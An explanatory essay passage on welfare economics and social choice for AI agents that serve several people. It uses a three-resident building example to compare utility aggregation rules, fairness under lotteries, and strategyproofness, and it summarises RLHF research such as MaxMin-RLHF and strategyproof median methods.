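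**Reported satisfaction.** Surveys ask people to rate their lives, often from 0 to 10. This measures well-being more directly than money does and doesn't favour the rich. But each answer depends on how a person uses the scale:

reported score = r(actual satisfaction)

If Ada's r differs from Ben's, they can both report 7 even though one is much more satisfied than the other. Even if everyone shares the same r, a rise from 4 to 5 may be larger or smaller than a rise from 8 to 9. This second problem affects a standard argument for redistribution, which relies on surveys finding that each extra dollar raises reported happiness by less as people get richer. Critics such as the economist Andrew Oswald point out that people may just be more reluctant to choose scores near the top of the scale.

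**Response times.** Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, use the speed of people's answers to investigate such questions. Many experiments have found that people decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. In the simplest version,

response time = c(strength of preference)

where c falls as strength rises. If analysts knew c exactly, they could work out how strengths are distributed in a population. If they know only that c falls, they can still draw some conclusions, which depend on what else they are willing to assume, for instance that c is the same for both answers. When Benkert and colleagues applied the method to a happiness survey, the data clearly rejected the idea that extra income adds more happiness as people get richer, and were consistent with its adding less.

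If Ada chooses the lift over the garden in one second and Cleo takes five seconds to choose the garden, Ada's preference may well be stronger, but Cleo may just be a slower reader. A baseline question can correct for general speed, but not for Cleo finding this particular question more confusing. Some choices are also quick because the person answers by instinct, or because the choice is easy. For example, people almost immediately choose a trip to Paris plus one dollar over the same trip without the dollar, although they care little about the dollar. To compare Ada with Cleo, the agent must also assume that equally strong preferences produce equally fast answers in both of them, which is itself a comparison between people.

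*ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models using annotators' response times as evidence of how strong their preferences are. A later section discusses what can be learned from annotators' comparisons without response times.

None of these three measures is good enough to set the residents' weights by itself, but they are more useful together because they fail for different reasons. If Ada would give up a large share of her income for the lift, reports that being stuck upstairs spoils her week, and answers without hesitation, the agent has a much better case for giving her a high weight than if it knew only one of these facts.

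### A common unit

Caradonna and Raines ask when a planner can consistently treat several people's utilities as measurements in the same unit. Their unit is a standard change that anyone can imagine adding to an outcome, in larger or smaller amounts. If x + t stands for outcome x with t units of the change added, the utilities are comparable when

U(x + t) = U(x) + t

for every person, every outcome and every feasible amount t. In other words, the same change adds the same number of points to everyone's utility. For example, if an extra pound always raised each resident's utility by one point, money would be a common unit.

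When the outcomes are lotteries, the change can be a shift in probabilities, but everyone must want it. No shift between the three projects alone would benefit every resident. For example, if the agent replaced insulation with a coin toss between the lift and the garden, Ada and Cleo would each gain 5 points but Ben would lose 10.

The agent therefore needs other outcomes to measure against. Suppose it asks the residents about three events that the fund can't bring about:

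| Outcome used for measuring | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the fund | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| The landlord repairs the front door | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| The city refurbishes the whole building | 180 | 100 | 100 |

Everyone thinks the theft is the worst outcome and the refurbishment the best. Several common units are now possible, and which project is chosen depends on the unit.

- **A one-point shift in probability from the theft to the door repair.** This adds 0.3 points to each resident's original utility. If we count it as the same gain for everyone, the original points are already comparable. The agent adds them with equal weights, which is one version of Harsanyi's sum, and the lift wins with 150.
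- **A one-point shift in probability from the theft to the refurbishment.** This adds 2 points for Ada and 1 each for Ben and Cleo. If we count it as the same gain for everyone, each of Ada's points is worth half as much as one of theirs. This is relative utilitarianism, with the theft at 0 and the refurbishment at 1. The garden wins with 1.30, ahead of insulation at 1.23 and the lift at 1.10.
- **An increase by a fixed percentage in the probability of every outcome except the theft.** This raises each person's gain over the theft by the same percentage. The comparable utilities are then the logarithms of those gains, and adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the gains themselves. The result is the Nash product. Insulation wins, with 65 × 45 × 45 = 131,625, against 72,000 for the garden and 48,000 for the lift.

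The Nash product requires a suitable worst outcome. The economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proposed it as a measure of social welfare in 1979. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) explains that they assumed a state among the worst imaginable for everyone, such as the death of all members of society.

Caradonna and Raines prove two results that narrow the choice. First, a planner with comparable utilities must add them up if the planner uses only comparisons of utility differences, treats all people alike, and satisfies independence and a strong version of the Pareto condition. Second, if people with expected-utility preferences are numerous and varied enough, the only common units are shifts in probability, percentage changes like the one above, and blends of the two. The three rules, which economists had defended on separate grounds, therefore all add up comparable utilities and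 differ only in the unit.

The theory also rules out some calculations. In one example, two taxes raise the same revenue from three households. The planner converts each household's utility into the amount of money that would buy the same satisfaction at a fixed set of prices. When these amounts are added up, the loss is 1.55 under the first tax and 1.31 under the second, so the second looks better. But the amounts don't share a common unit, even though they are all in money at the same prices. When the planner uses utilities that do share a unit, the loss is 0.65 under the first tax and 0.88 under the second, so the first does less harm.

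This is a good answer to Luce and Raiffa because it shows what an "outside thing" could be and how to test whether a set of utilities shares one. But it doesn't show which unit is right. Caradonna and Raines write that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical considerations, and they don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel. A common unit also lets an agent compare only differences in utility, so an agent using maximin still needs another way to compare levels.

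The ethical choice is at least easier to discuss in this form. Few residents could say whether Ada's points should count for half as much as Ben's, but they could discuss whether a working front door matters equally to all three. If Ada can't get through the broken door without help, it probably matters more to her. Each of her original points would then count for more than a point of Ben's or Cleo's, which would strengthen the case for the lift.

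## Dividing gains and losses fairly

Suppose the residents agree on a unit and a zero point, so that the agent can compare how much each of them would gain and how well off each would end up. It still has to decide how much extra weight to give the worse off. The lift has the highest total, but Ada gets 100 of its 150 points and Ben gets only 10. The main rules respond to this unevenness differently:

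| Rule | Lift | Insulation | Roof garden | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 150 | 135 | 120 | Lift |
| Sum of square roots | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.5 | Insulation |
| Nash product | 40,000 | 91,125 | 0 | Insulation |
| Maximin | 10 | 45 | 0 | Insulation |
| Highest total with a floor of 20 | 71% chance | 29% chance | no chance | A lottery with an expected total of 145.7 |

Three of these rules pick insulation, but they allow different sacrifices of total utility for an even result. The *equal-equivalent* of a distribution, a measure used in *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006), shows the difference. It is the level of utility that would be just as good as the distribution if everyone had it. For the lift, it is 50 under the sum, 42.2 with square roots, 34.2 under the Nash product and 10 under maximin. Poorer insulation that gave each resident 40 points would therefore still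 beat the lift under the Nash product and maximin, but lose under the sum and with square roots.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Utilitarians defend the plain sum of utilities as the impartial choice, because a point of utility counts the same whoever gets it. They add that utilities already reflect need. If £100 does more for a poor resident than for a rich one, the poor resident gains more points from it, and giving extra weight to that gain would count the same need twice.

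Critics object that a total doesn't show who gets what. A project that gave Ada 150 points and the others nothing would have the same total as the lift, and so would one that gave everybody 50. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) criticizes averaging for the same reason. A utilitarian can answer that gains tend to even out over many decisions. That is plausible if the residents' needs vary from year to year, but not if Ben loses every time.

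Prioritarians add up f(U) instead of U, where f is a function that rises more slowly the better off a person already is. With square roots, lifting Ben from 10 to 20 points adds 1.31 to the score, while lifting Ada from 90 to 100 adds 0.51. Economists often write such rules as one family:

the sum of U^(1 − α) / (1 − α) over all people

The number α sets how much priority the worse-off get. A small gain for someone at 10 points counts 4^α times as much as the same gain for someone at 40. When α is 0, the two gains count equally and the rule is the plain sum. When α is 0.5, the worse-off person's gain counts twice as much, which is the square-root rule. When α is 1, it counts four times as much, and logarithms replace the formula, giving the same ranking as the Nash product. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin.

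The most common complaint about priority is that nothing in the theory determines the right α. But a designer who uses the sum has also chosen a value, α = 0. The designer can at least report how much the decision depends on α. Insulation ranks above the lift once α exceeds about a third, so people who favour the worse off more strongly than that can agree to choose insulation even if they disagree about the exact α.

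Priority is different from valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose the agent scores each project by

(1 − a) × total − a × average gap between two residents

and sets a at 0.8. The gaps under the lift are 90, 60 and 30, so their average is 60 and the lift scores 0.2 × 150 − 0.8 × 60 = −18. Leaving the fund unspent gives everybody 0 points and scores 0. The agent would rather waste the money than build a lift that all three residents prefer to nothing. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It doesn't affect prioritarians, because under their rule a gain for anyone raises the score.

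### Maximin and leximin

The best-known argument for maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, although Amartya Sen was the first to state the rule exactly, in 1970, according to *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, since they could not estimate the odds and would have to live with the result. Harsanyi used the same thought experiment to defend utilitarianism. He argued that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and would therefore choose the highest average. Someone who is equally likely to be Ada, Ben or Cleo expects 50 points from the lift and 45 from insulation.

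Maximin ignores gains that leave the lowest score unchanged. If the insulation contractor offered a free ramp worth 20 extra points to Ada, the lowest score would stay at 45, so maximin would rank the outcomes with and without the ramp equally. *Leximin* fixes this by comparing the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. It ranks the outcome with the ramp higher, because the highest of the three scores rises and the other two stay the same. A theorem also supports leximin. If an agent may compare only levels of utility, leximin is the only ranking that favours every gain that harms nobody and every transfer that narrows the gap between two people.

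Neither maximin nor leximin limits how much other people may lose. Suppose the insulation were so thin that it gave each resident only 11 points. Both rules would still choose it over the lift, because Ben would have 11 points instead of 10. Ada would lose 89 points and Cleo 29 so that Ben could gain one. The square-root rule and the Nash product would both switch to the lift.

Rawls's defenders can reply that he proposed the principle for a society's basic institutions, where the worst position may mean a life without rights or security, not for spending a building fund. This is a reasonable defense of Rawls, but it is less help to a designer who wants to put maximin into an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, some of which will involve trades like Ben's one point for Ada's 89.

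### The Nash product and the fallback

The Nash product comes from a theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. In the notation of *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), it picks the option that maximises

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ)

where each d is a person's fallback, meaning the utility they get if the group reaches no agreement. The table sets every fallback at 0. The garden scores 0 because it gives Ada nothing beyond her fallback, so she has no reason to accept it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, therefore treat the product as a *contractualist* rule, one that looks for what everybody could agree to. It also has a practical advantage. Multiplying all of Ada's points by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice doesn't depend on her unit.

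The result does depend on Ada's fallback. Suppose the council would give her a stairlift worth 40 points to her if the residents failed to agree. Her gain is now 60 from the lift and 5 from insulation. The products of the residents' gains become 60 × 10 × 40 = 24,000 for the lift and 5 × 45 × 45 = 10,125 for insulation. The garden would leave her worse off than no deal. Ada gets her lift because she needs the agreement less, and by the same logic a tenant with nowhere else to go would get less.

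Moore and colleagues don't consider the fallback a serious obstacle, since anyone who can estimate the utilities of several proposals can usually estimate the utility of doing nothing. But a fallback that can be measured may still be an unfair baseline. If Ben and Cleo could force the garden through by majority vote, their realistic fallback would be 60 points each, and neither would gain from any other project. An agent that wants a fair compromise should measure gains from a baseline the residents could defend to each other, such as leaving the fund unspent, rather than from whatever the strongest party can impose.

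The product also conflicts with the axioms of expected utility. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* proves that no aggregation rule can meet the paper's rationality condition and always agree with Nash's solution. In the example of the powered door and the bike rack from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, the product is 0 if the agent simply buys one of them. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, Ada and Ben each expect 25 points, so the product is 625. The agent therefore prefers the toss to either purchase, which violates the independence axiom.

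### A guaranteed floor

A designer who likes the sum but worries about Ben can add a floor. The agent then maximises the total among plans that leave everybody with at least a set minimum. Suppose the floor is 20 points, the agent may use a lottery, and only expected utility has to reach the floor. If the lift gets probability p and insulation gets the rest, Ben expects

10p + 45(1 − p) = 45 − 35p

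which is at least 20 as long as p is no more than 5/7, or about 71%. The expected total at that point is 145.7, and no lottery involving the garden does better.

Raising the floor moves the agent steadily towards maximin. With a floor of 30 points, the lift's chance falls to 43%. With a floor of 45, only insulation is left, and no plan can guarantee 50. *Projection Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result for training language models on several objectives. If the developer requires each objective to reach a threshold, and sets it close to the highest level that all of them can reach together, the result is close to maximin's.

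A problem with floors is that they treat gains just below the floor very differently from gains just above it. An agent with a floor of 20 will let Ada lose as many points as necessary to raise Ben from 19 to 20, as long as she stays at 20 or above, but it won't let her lose even two points to raise him from 20 to 21. This is hard to defend if 20 is just a number, and much easier if the floor marks something real, such as being able to get into one's own home. Floors can also be combined with other rules. The Nash product does not by itself keep everyone at an acceptable level, so *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation* adds a penalty for outcomes outside the range that all parties could accept.

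Another problem with the 71% lottery is that it gives Ben 20 points only on average, and he ends with 10 if the lift is drawn. If the floor must hold after the draw as well as before it, insulation is the only project that qualifies.

### Fairness before and after the draw

Peter Diamond raised a related objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose the building has one parking space, Ben and Cleo have equal claims to it, and each would gain 50 points from it. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the space to Ben, but the expected total is 50 either way, so an agent that follows Harsanyi is indifferent and may toss the coin. If Cleo would gain only 49 points, however, the agent must give Ben the space. Someone who agrees with Diamond might still prefer the coin toss, accepting a lower expected total of 49.5 so that Cleo has a chance. According to *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*,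 even very weak fairness requirements of this kind contradict the independence axiom.

Fleurbaey uses three lotteries to explain the dispute. The parking space can illustrate them if both residents again gain 50 points. In the third plan, the agent gives up the space for a 50% chance of getting two.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give Ben the space | Ben 50, Cleo 0 | Ben 50, Cleo 0 |
| Toss for the space | Ben 50, Cleo 0 | Ben 0, Cleo 50 |
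| Gamble for two spaces | Ben 50, Cleo 50 | Ben 0, Cleo 0 |

Intuitively, the toss is better than giving Ben the space, because both people have a chance. The gamble is better still, because they also end up equal. The utilitarian sum is the same for all three. An agent that looks only at the distribution *after* the draw can't distinguish giving Ben the space from the toss, since each always produces one winner and one loser. An agent that looks only at people's prospects *before* the draw can't distinguish the toss from the gamble, since each person has a 50% chance in both.

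Peter Hammond objected that judging prospects before the draw leads to absurd behaviour. If the coin favours Ben, the agent must again choose between giving him the space and tossing a coin, so a second toss would seem fairer, and then a third. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that the agent can take the past into account, because Cleo has already had her chance. John Broome proposed keeping Harsanyi's sum and counting unfair treatment as a harm to the person who suffers it. Cleo would then lose points if the agent gave Ben the space without a toss, so tossing the coin would have the higher total. This preserves the theorem, but somebody has to decide how many points a fair chance is worth.

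Fleurbaey defends judging after the draw. Suppose the space will go to whoever's name is in an envelope. If we open it and the name is Ben's, the plan is the same as giving Ben the space. If the name is Cleo's, an impartial agent should think the plan equally good. Sealing the envelope shouldn't change this. A coin toss is like the sealed envelope, because one of the two will win and the agent doesn't know which. An observer who knew everything would think the coin toss exactly as good as giving Ben the space, so an impartial agent who knows less should think so too.

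The argument also challenges the Pareto condition. Suppose Ben and Cleo can either have 45 points each for certain or toss a coin, with the winner getting 100 points and the loser 0. Both prefer the toss, because each expects 50 points from it. An agent that adds up the square roots of their points after the toss scores the toss at 10 and the certain option at 13.4, so it overrules them. Fleurbaey would accept this, since the agent knows that one of them will get 0 despite expecting 50. This resembles Mongin's complaint about spurious unanimity, although here Ben and Cleo agree on the odds. An agent that instead adds up the square roots of each person's expected utility respects their wishes but violates the independence axiom.

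Fleurbaey concedes that the coin toss would still be better if the fixed winner were chosen for being, say, the niece of the king's butler. This matters a great deal for an AI agent, because Cleo can watch a coin land but can't easily check whether an agent that picked Ben did so impartially. A public lottery is therefore a good way to settle ties even if Fleurbaey is right about what makes outcomes good. It is harder to say how large a loss in the total a lottery can justify.

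The same dispute arises when lives are at stake. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people are much more willing to rescue identified victims than to prevent future deaths, even if prevention saves more lives. Suppose ten people each have a 50% chance of dying and 990 others each have a 1% chance. A rescue would cut the ten people's risk to 20% and save three lives on average, while a safety programme would cut the others' risk to 0.6% and save about four. An agent that judges by how many people end up dying chooses the programme, while one that aims to even out people's risks may choose the rescue.

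### What people choose when groups must compromise

Philosophers usually test these rules against their own intuitions about a few chosen cases. Moore and colleagues instead generated many cases and asked other people. Participants imagined that a health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Each proposal would, for example, shorten the wait for an appointment or cut the cost of a visit. In one case, the savings in dollars were:

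| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two and the Nash product favours proposal three. Participants chose "the best compromise". They were workers on Mechanical Turk, all living in the United States, who had passed a test in reading charts; only 646 of 3,239 people passed. The researchers assigned 102 participants to each of four conditions. Some saw a bar chart in which the option with the highest sum covered the largest area, some a three-dimensional chart in which the option with the highest product had the largest volume, some saw both charts, and some saw only the numbers. When the two rules disagreed, participants chose as follows:

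| Participants saw | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |

Support for the product was highest among people whose chart emphasised the sum, so the charts probably did not create the preference. The charts also helped people understand the task. When both rules recommended the same proposal, 64% to 76% of participants with charts chose it, compared with 42% of those without. Guessing would have produced 33%.

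The experiment is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave a group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence that they favour the Nash product in particular. When the recommendations differed, participants also preferred the product's option to maximin's and to that of a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total. But when the weight on inequality was 0.2 or 0.3, the penalty rule and the product recommended the same option in every case tested, so the data can't show which of the two people prefer. The product's recommendation also depends on the fallback being near zero. If each group's fallback were 100 dollars worse, each group would gain 151 under proposal three, and the groups would gain 101, 201 and 201 under proposal two. Proposal two would then have the higher product, and the two rules would recommend the same proposal. A replication that varied the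 fallback, preferably with participants from several countries, would show whether people care about gains in the way the product requires.

Moore and colleagues gave the same tasks to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. With no description, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the option with the largest product in 63 of 72 trials and never chose the one with the largest sum. Claude 3 Opus chose the option with the largest product in 67 of 72. An older model, davinci-002, performed no better than chance. When one option had both the largest sum and the largest product, however, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 of 40 trials. People who saw only numbers chose it about as often, but people who saw an area chart chose it much more often than GPT-4 did, even when GPT-4 had the matching description. GPT-4 could identify the largest sum or product when asked, so it was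 able to do the arithmetic but did not apply it. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones would do.

In existing data, the rules usually give the same answer. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three collections of moral judgments, the answers differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, 3 of 291 and 89 of 12,600. Bakker and colleagues had earlier trained a model to write statements that a divided group could accept, and they also found little difference between the sum, the product and the minimum. A designer might reasonably check whether the choice of rule changes any decisions before arguing about it.

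### Maximin as a training objective

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put maximin into the training of language models. Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, which in effect averages the annotators' preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that this disadvantages minorities from the design stage. MaxMin-RLHF works differently:

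1. It sorts the annotators into groups. Starting with several reward models, it assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats until the groups settle.
2. It finds the group whose reward model gives the AI model's current outputs the lowest average score.
3. It adjusts the AI model to raise that group's score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and then returns to step 2.

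In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators with conflicting tastes. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's only 42%. In one of three data sets, the minority preferred the answers of the model trained on the lopsided data to the original model's 45% of the time, compared with 60% for MaxMin-RLHF's answers. The majority did no worse under MaxMin-RLHF in that data set, preferring its answers 57.5% of the time, compared with 55% for the other trained model. The test had only 50 questions, so differences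 of a few points mean little, but the minority did at least ten points better under MaxMin-RLHF in all three data sets.

These groups were easy to please together, since a review can be both short and positive. The experiments did not include the cases that worry maximin's critics, where a small gain for one group causes a large loss for another.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) later showed another weakness of the method, which is that it serves minorities worst when they are small. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so a small group's reward model is inaccurate, and the AI model is then trained to satisfy preferences that the group doesn't have. In a repeat of the film-review experiment, the minority had to make up about 20% of the annotators before it came close to parity.

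Their remedy is to use everybody's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data to learn only how it differs. In a version of the film-review task where both groups liked brevity and the minority made up 1% of annotators, this raised the minority's score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for training on the true preferences. On school mathematics problems, where the minority liked long explanations and made up 5% of annotators, it raised the minority's score from 0.14 to 0.29. When the minority's share was 15% or 20%, however, the original method did slightly better. A developer could also collect more comparisons from the groups it understands least. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies welfare rules to decide whose feedback to gather.

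*MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of compute. *GTAlign* (2025) used a reward that multiplies a score for the user's welfare by one for the model's, each raised to a power, and reports an average improvement of 7.2% in its measure of social welfare. Because one of the two parties is the model, the result doesn't show how multiplying scores would divide gains between people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* supports MaxMin-RLHF and similar methods because they make the aggregation rule explicit, but cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

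An auditor should also ask how such a system decides which group is worst off. A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two outputs' scores. Adding 5 to every score in the minority's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, but the minority might no longer have the lowest average, in which case training would prioritise the majority instead. The developer therefore has to set a common zero point, for example by giving the original model's answers a score of 0 for every group. The system then compares how much each group has gained since training began, so it may favour a group that was well served from the start over one that was not.

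## Preventing people from gaining by false reports

So far, the residents have told the agent the truth, but the utilitarian sum gives Ben a reason to lie. The honest totals are 150 for the lift, 135 for insulation and 120 for the roof garden, and the lift is worth only 10 points to him. If he reports 0 for the lift and 100 for the garden, the totals become 140, 135 and 160. The agent then builds the garden, which is really worth 60 points to Ben, and the true total falls by 30.

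Capping reports at 100 doesn't stop this, since Ben stayed within the cap and the others can exaggerate too. Ada can't rate the lift any higher, but she can raise insulation from 45 to 100, and it then wins with 190. Cleo can respond by reporting 100 for the garden and 0 for everything else, which puts the garden ahead of insulation by 200 to 145. Ada can't get a better result by changing her report again. The agent ends up with the majority's choice, and the reported strengths no longer show how strongly each person feels.

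Other rules have the same weakness. If everyone reports honestly, maximin picks insulation. But if Ada reports 5 for insulation instead of 45, insulation's lowest score falls below the lift's 10, and she gets the lift. Under the Borda rule, which uses only rankings, the garden beats insulation by 4 points to 3 when everyone is honest. If Ada falsely ranks insulation first, the two tie, and a coin toss gives her an even chance of avoiding the garden.

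### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved how few such rules exist. As Gibbard (1977) explains in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, any rule that picks one option from people's rankings, without using chance, has at least one of three defects:

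- Someone can sometimes gain by giving a false ranking.
- One person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
- No more than two outcomes are possible.

Like Arrow's theorem, this result allows people to rank the options in any order. It shows that someone can sometimes gain by a false report, but not how often this happens. Ben needs a fair idea of what Ada and Cleo will report before he knows which lie will help him. Still, a rule that rewards well-informed liars disadvantages people who are honest or who know less about what others will report.

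Chance helps a little, and Gibbard describes two strategyproof schemes that use it. In one, the organiser draws one ballot at random and chooses that voter's favourite. In the other, the organiser draws two options at random and uses the ballots to hold a majority vote between them. A false ranking can then change the result only if the voter has put those two options in the wrong order, and any such change hurts the voter.

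Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one person's ballot or can choose only between a fixed pair of options. He considered all such lotteries "grossly defective" for community decisions. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) mentions a more optimistic reading, that many of these rules are reasonable, and examines how close they can get to the highest total utility.

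### What random dictatorship costs

Drawing a ballot from a hat is a *random dictatorship*, a rule that gives each person a fixed probability of making the choice alone. With at least three options, it is the only strategyproof rule based on rankings that never picks an option everyone ranks below another. Aanund Hylland proved in unpublished work that even if people report how strongly they prefer each option, only random dictatorships are strategyproof and always pick everyone's favourite whenever there is one. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof.

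In the building, a random dictatorship with equal chances picks the lift with probability 1/3 and the garden with probability 2/3. The expected total is 130, compared with 150 for the lift. Insulation would give 135 but is never picked, because it is nobody's favourite.

The loss can be much larger. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which a random dictatorship never picks. If each voter gives 100 points to their favourite, 90 to the shared second choice and 0 to everything else, the second choice totals 90,000 points and each favourite totals 100. Every voter would prefer the second choice to the random draw, from which they expect only 0.1 points. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule can avoid all such unanimously disliked lotteries only by making one person a permanent dictator.

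### Asking for less information

These theorems allow people to have any preferences at all. If preferences are simpler, a designer has more choice.

Single-peaked preferences, such as those about the thermostat, are one example. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo most prefer 18, 20 and 22 degrees. If the agent uses the average, Cleo can get 22 by claiming to want 28. If it uses the median, that claim leaves the setting at 20, and any lie that did change the setting would move it further from 22. The drawback is that the median ignores how strongly people feel, so the agent would choose 20 even if that temperature made Cleo ill.

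A designer can also ask people only which answer they prefer, not how strongly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a model that faces many questions with two possible answers each, and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the answers. Nobody can gain by lying if the designer settles each question separately, using a rule under which an extra vote never hurts an answer and a unanimous vote always wins. Random dictatorship is one such rule, and a single model can reproduce its average effects by varying its answers at random. A later section covers the related finding that pooled RLHF acts like sampling an annotator.

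In the worst case, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible gain over choosing answers at random. This can happen when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, because the mild preference usually prevails. The loss was limited in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much things mattered, not about which option was better. A designer shouldn't expect the same in the building, where Ada strongly wants what the other two mildly oppose.

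### Median-of-MLEs

Annotators can also lie when they compare a model's outputs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, shown here as brevity and warmth. One annotator cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both features, while reply B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators answer truthfully, reply A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator answers as though they disliked warmth as much as they like brevity, reply A's total falls to 0.5 while reply B's stays at 0.75, and the developer trains the model to give reply B, which the first annotator prefers. An annotator can gain from a similar lie under MaxMin-RLHF.

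In the worst case, a single annotator can reduce the total almost to nothing by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. But strategyproof methods, which remove any gain from false reports, can also lower the total. With k annotators, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best total in the worst case.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of values under which the observed data would be most probable. The method has four steps:

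1. For each annotator separately, estimate the weights on the features that best explain their comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data leave plausible.
3. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights. Because each annotator's true weights could be anywhere in their range, this produces a set of possible medians.
4. Score every version of the model using the least favourable medians in the set, and choose the version with the highest score.

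Suppose three annotators' weights on length are −2, −1 and 1. Both the average and the median are negative, so the model should be brief. If the third annotator falsely reports a weight of 10, the average rises to 2.3 and the model becomes wordy, but the median stays at −1. The median would also stay at −1 if the weight of 10 were real, so the median, like the thermostat rule, doesn't reflect how strongly that annotator prefers longer answers.

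If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. With limited data, a small error can turn a positive weight into a negative one, so someone could still gain by lying. The upper limit on that gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover every kind of reply that a lie might lead the model to give, not just the best replies.

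With d features, k annotators and n comparisons each, the loss compared with the best total is at most about

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best replies. Going from 10 annotators to 40 halves the first term, but each annotator must then make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing.

The method avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as detail and brevity. The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as more annotators join, which need not happen. If 60% of annotators have a weight of −1 and 40% have a weight of 3, the average is 0.6 but the median is −1, however many annotators there are.

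### Payments and limits on influence

Economists often propose charging people for the effect of their reports. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, each person pays the amount by which their report lowers everyone else's total. Suppose a point is worth £1 to each resident. Ben's lie replaces the lift with the garden and lowers Ada's and Cleo's combined total from 140 to 60, so he would pay £80 for a change worth £50 to him, leaving him £30 worse off than if he had been honest.

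But Ada would have to pay even if everyone was honest. Without her report, the agent would build the garden. Building the lift instead leaves Ben and Cleo 70 points worse off, so she owes £70. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical. Like other measures in money, payments also favour the rich.

A less demanding approach is to limit each person's influence. If 1,000 people rate an option from 0 to 100, one liar can move the average by at most 0.1 points, but if only three people rate it, one liar can move it by up to 33. A limit also gives little protection if honest people use only a small part of the scale. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case, the liar reports the greatest strength the method allows, which slightly outweighs all the honest annotators combined.

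The agent could instead give each resident a fixed number of points to spread over a year's decisions. If Ben exaggerates how much he cares about the garden, he has fewer points left for parking. This discourages lying, but it doesn't make the rule strategyproof, because Ben would still have a reason to save his points for close decisions.

### Acting for the machine

People can also mislead a machine that learns by watching them. Fickinger and colleagues study this in *multi-principal assistance games*, in which one robot tries to maximise the sum of several people's utilities without knowing their preferences at first. Someone who had the robot to themselves would gain by showing it clearly what they want, but people who share it have a reason to exaggerate their likes and dislikes.

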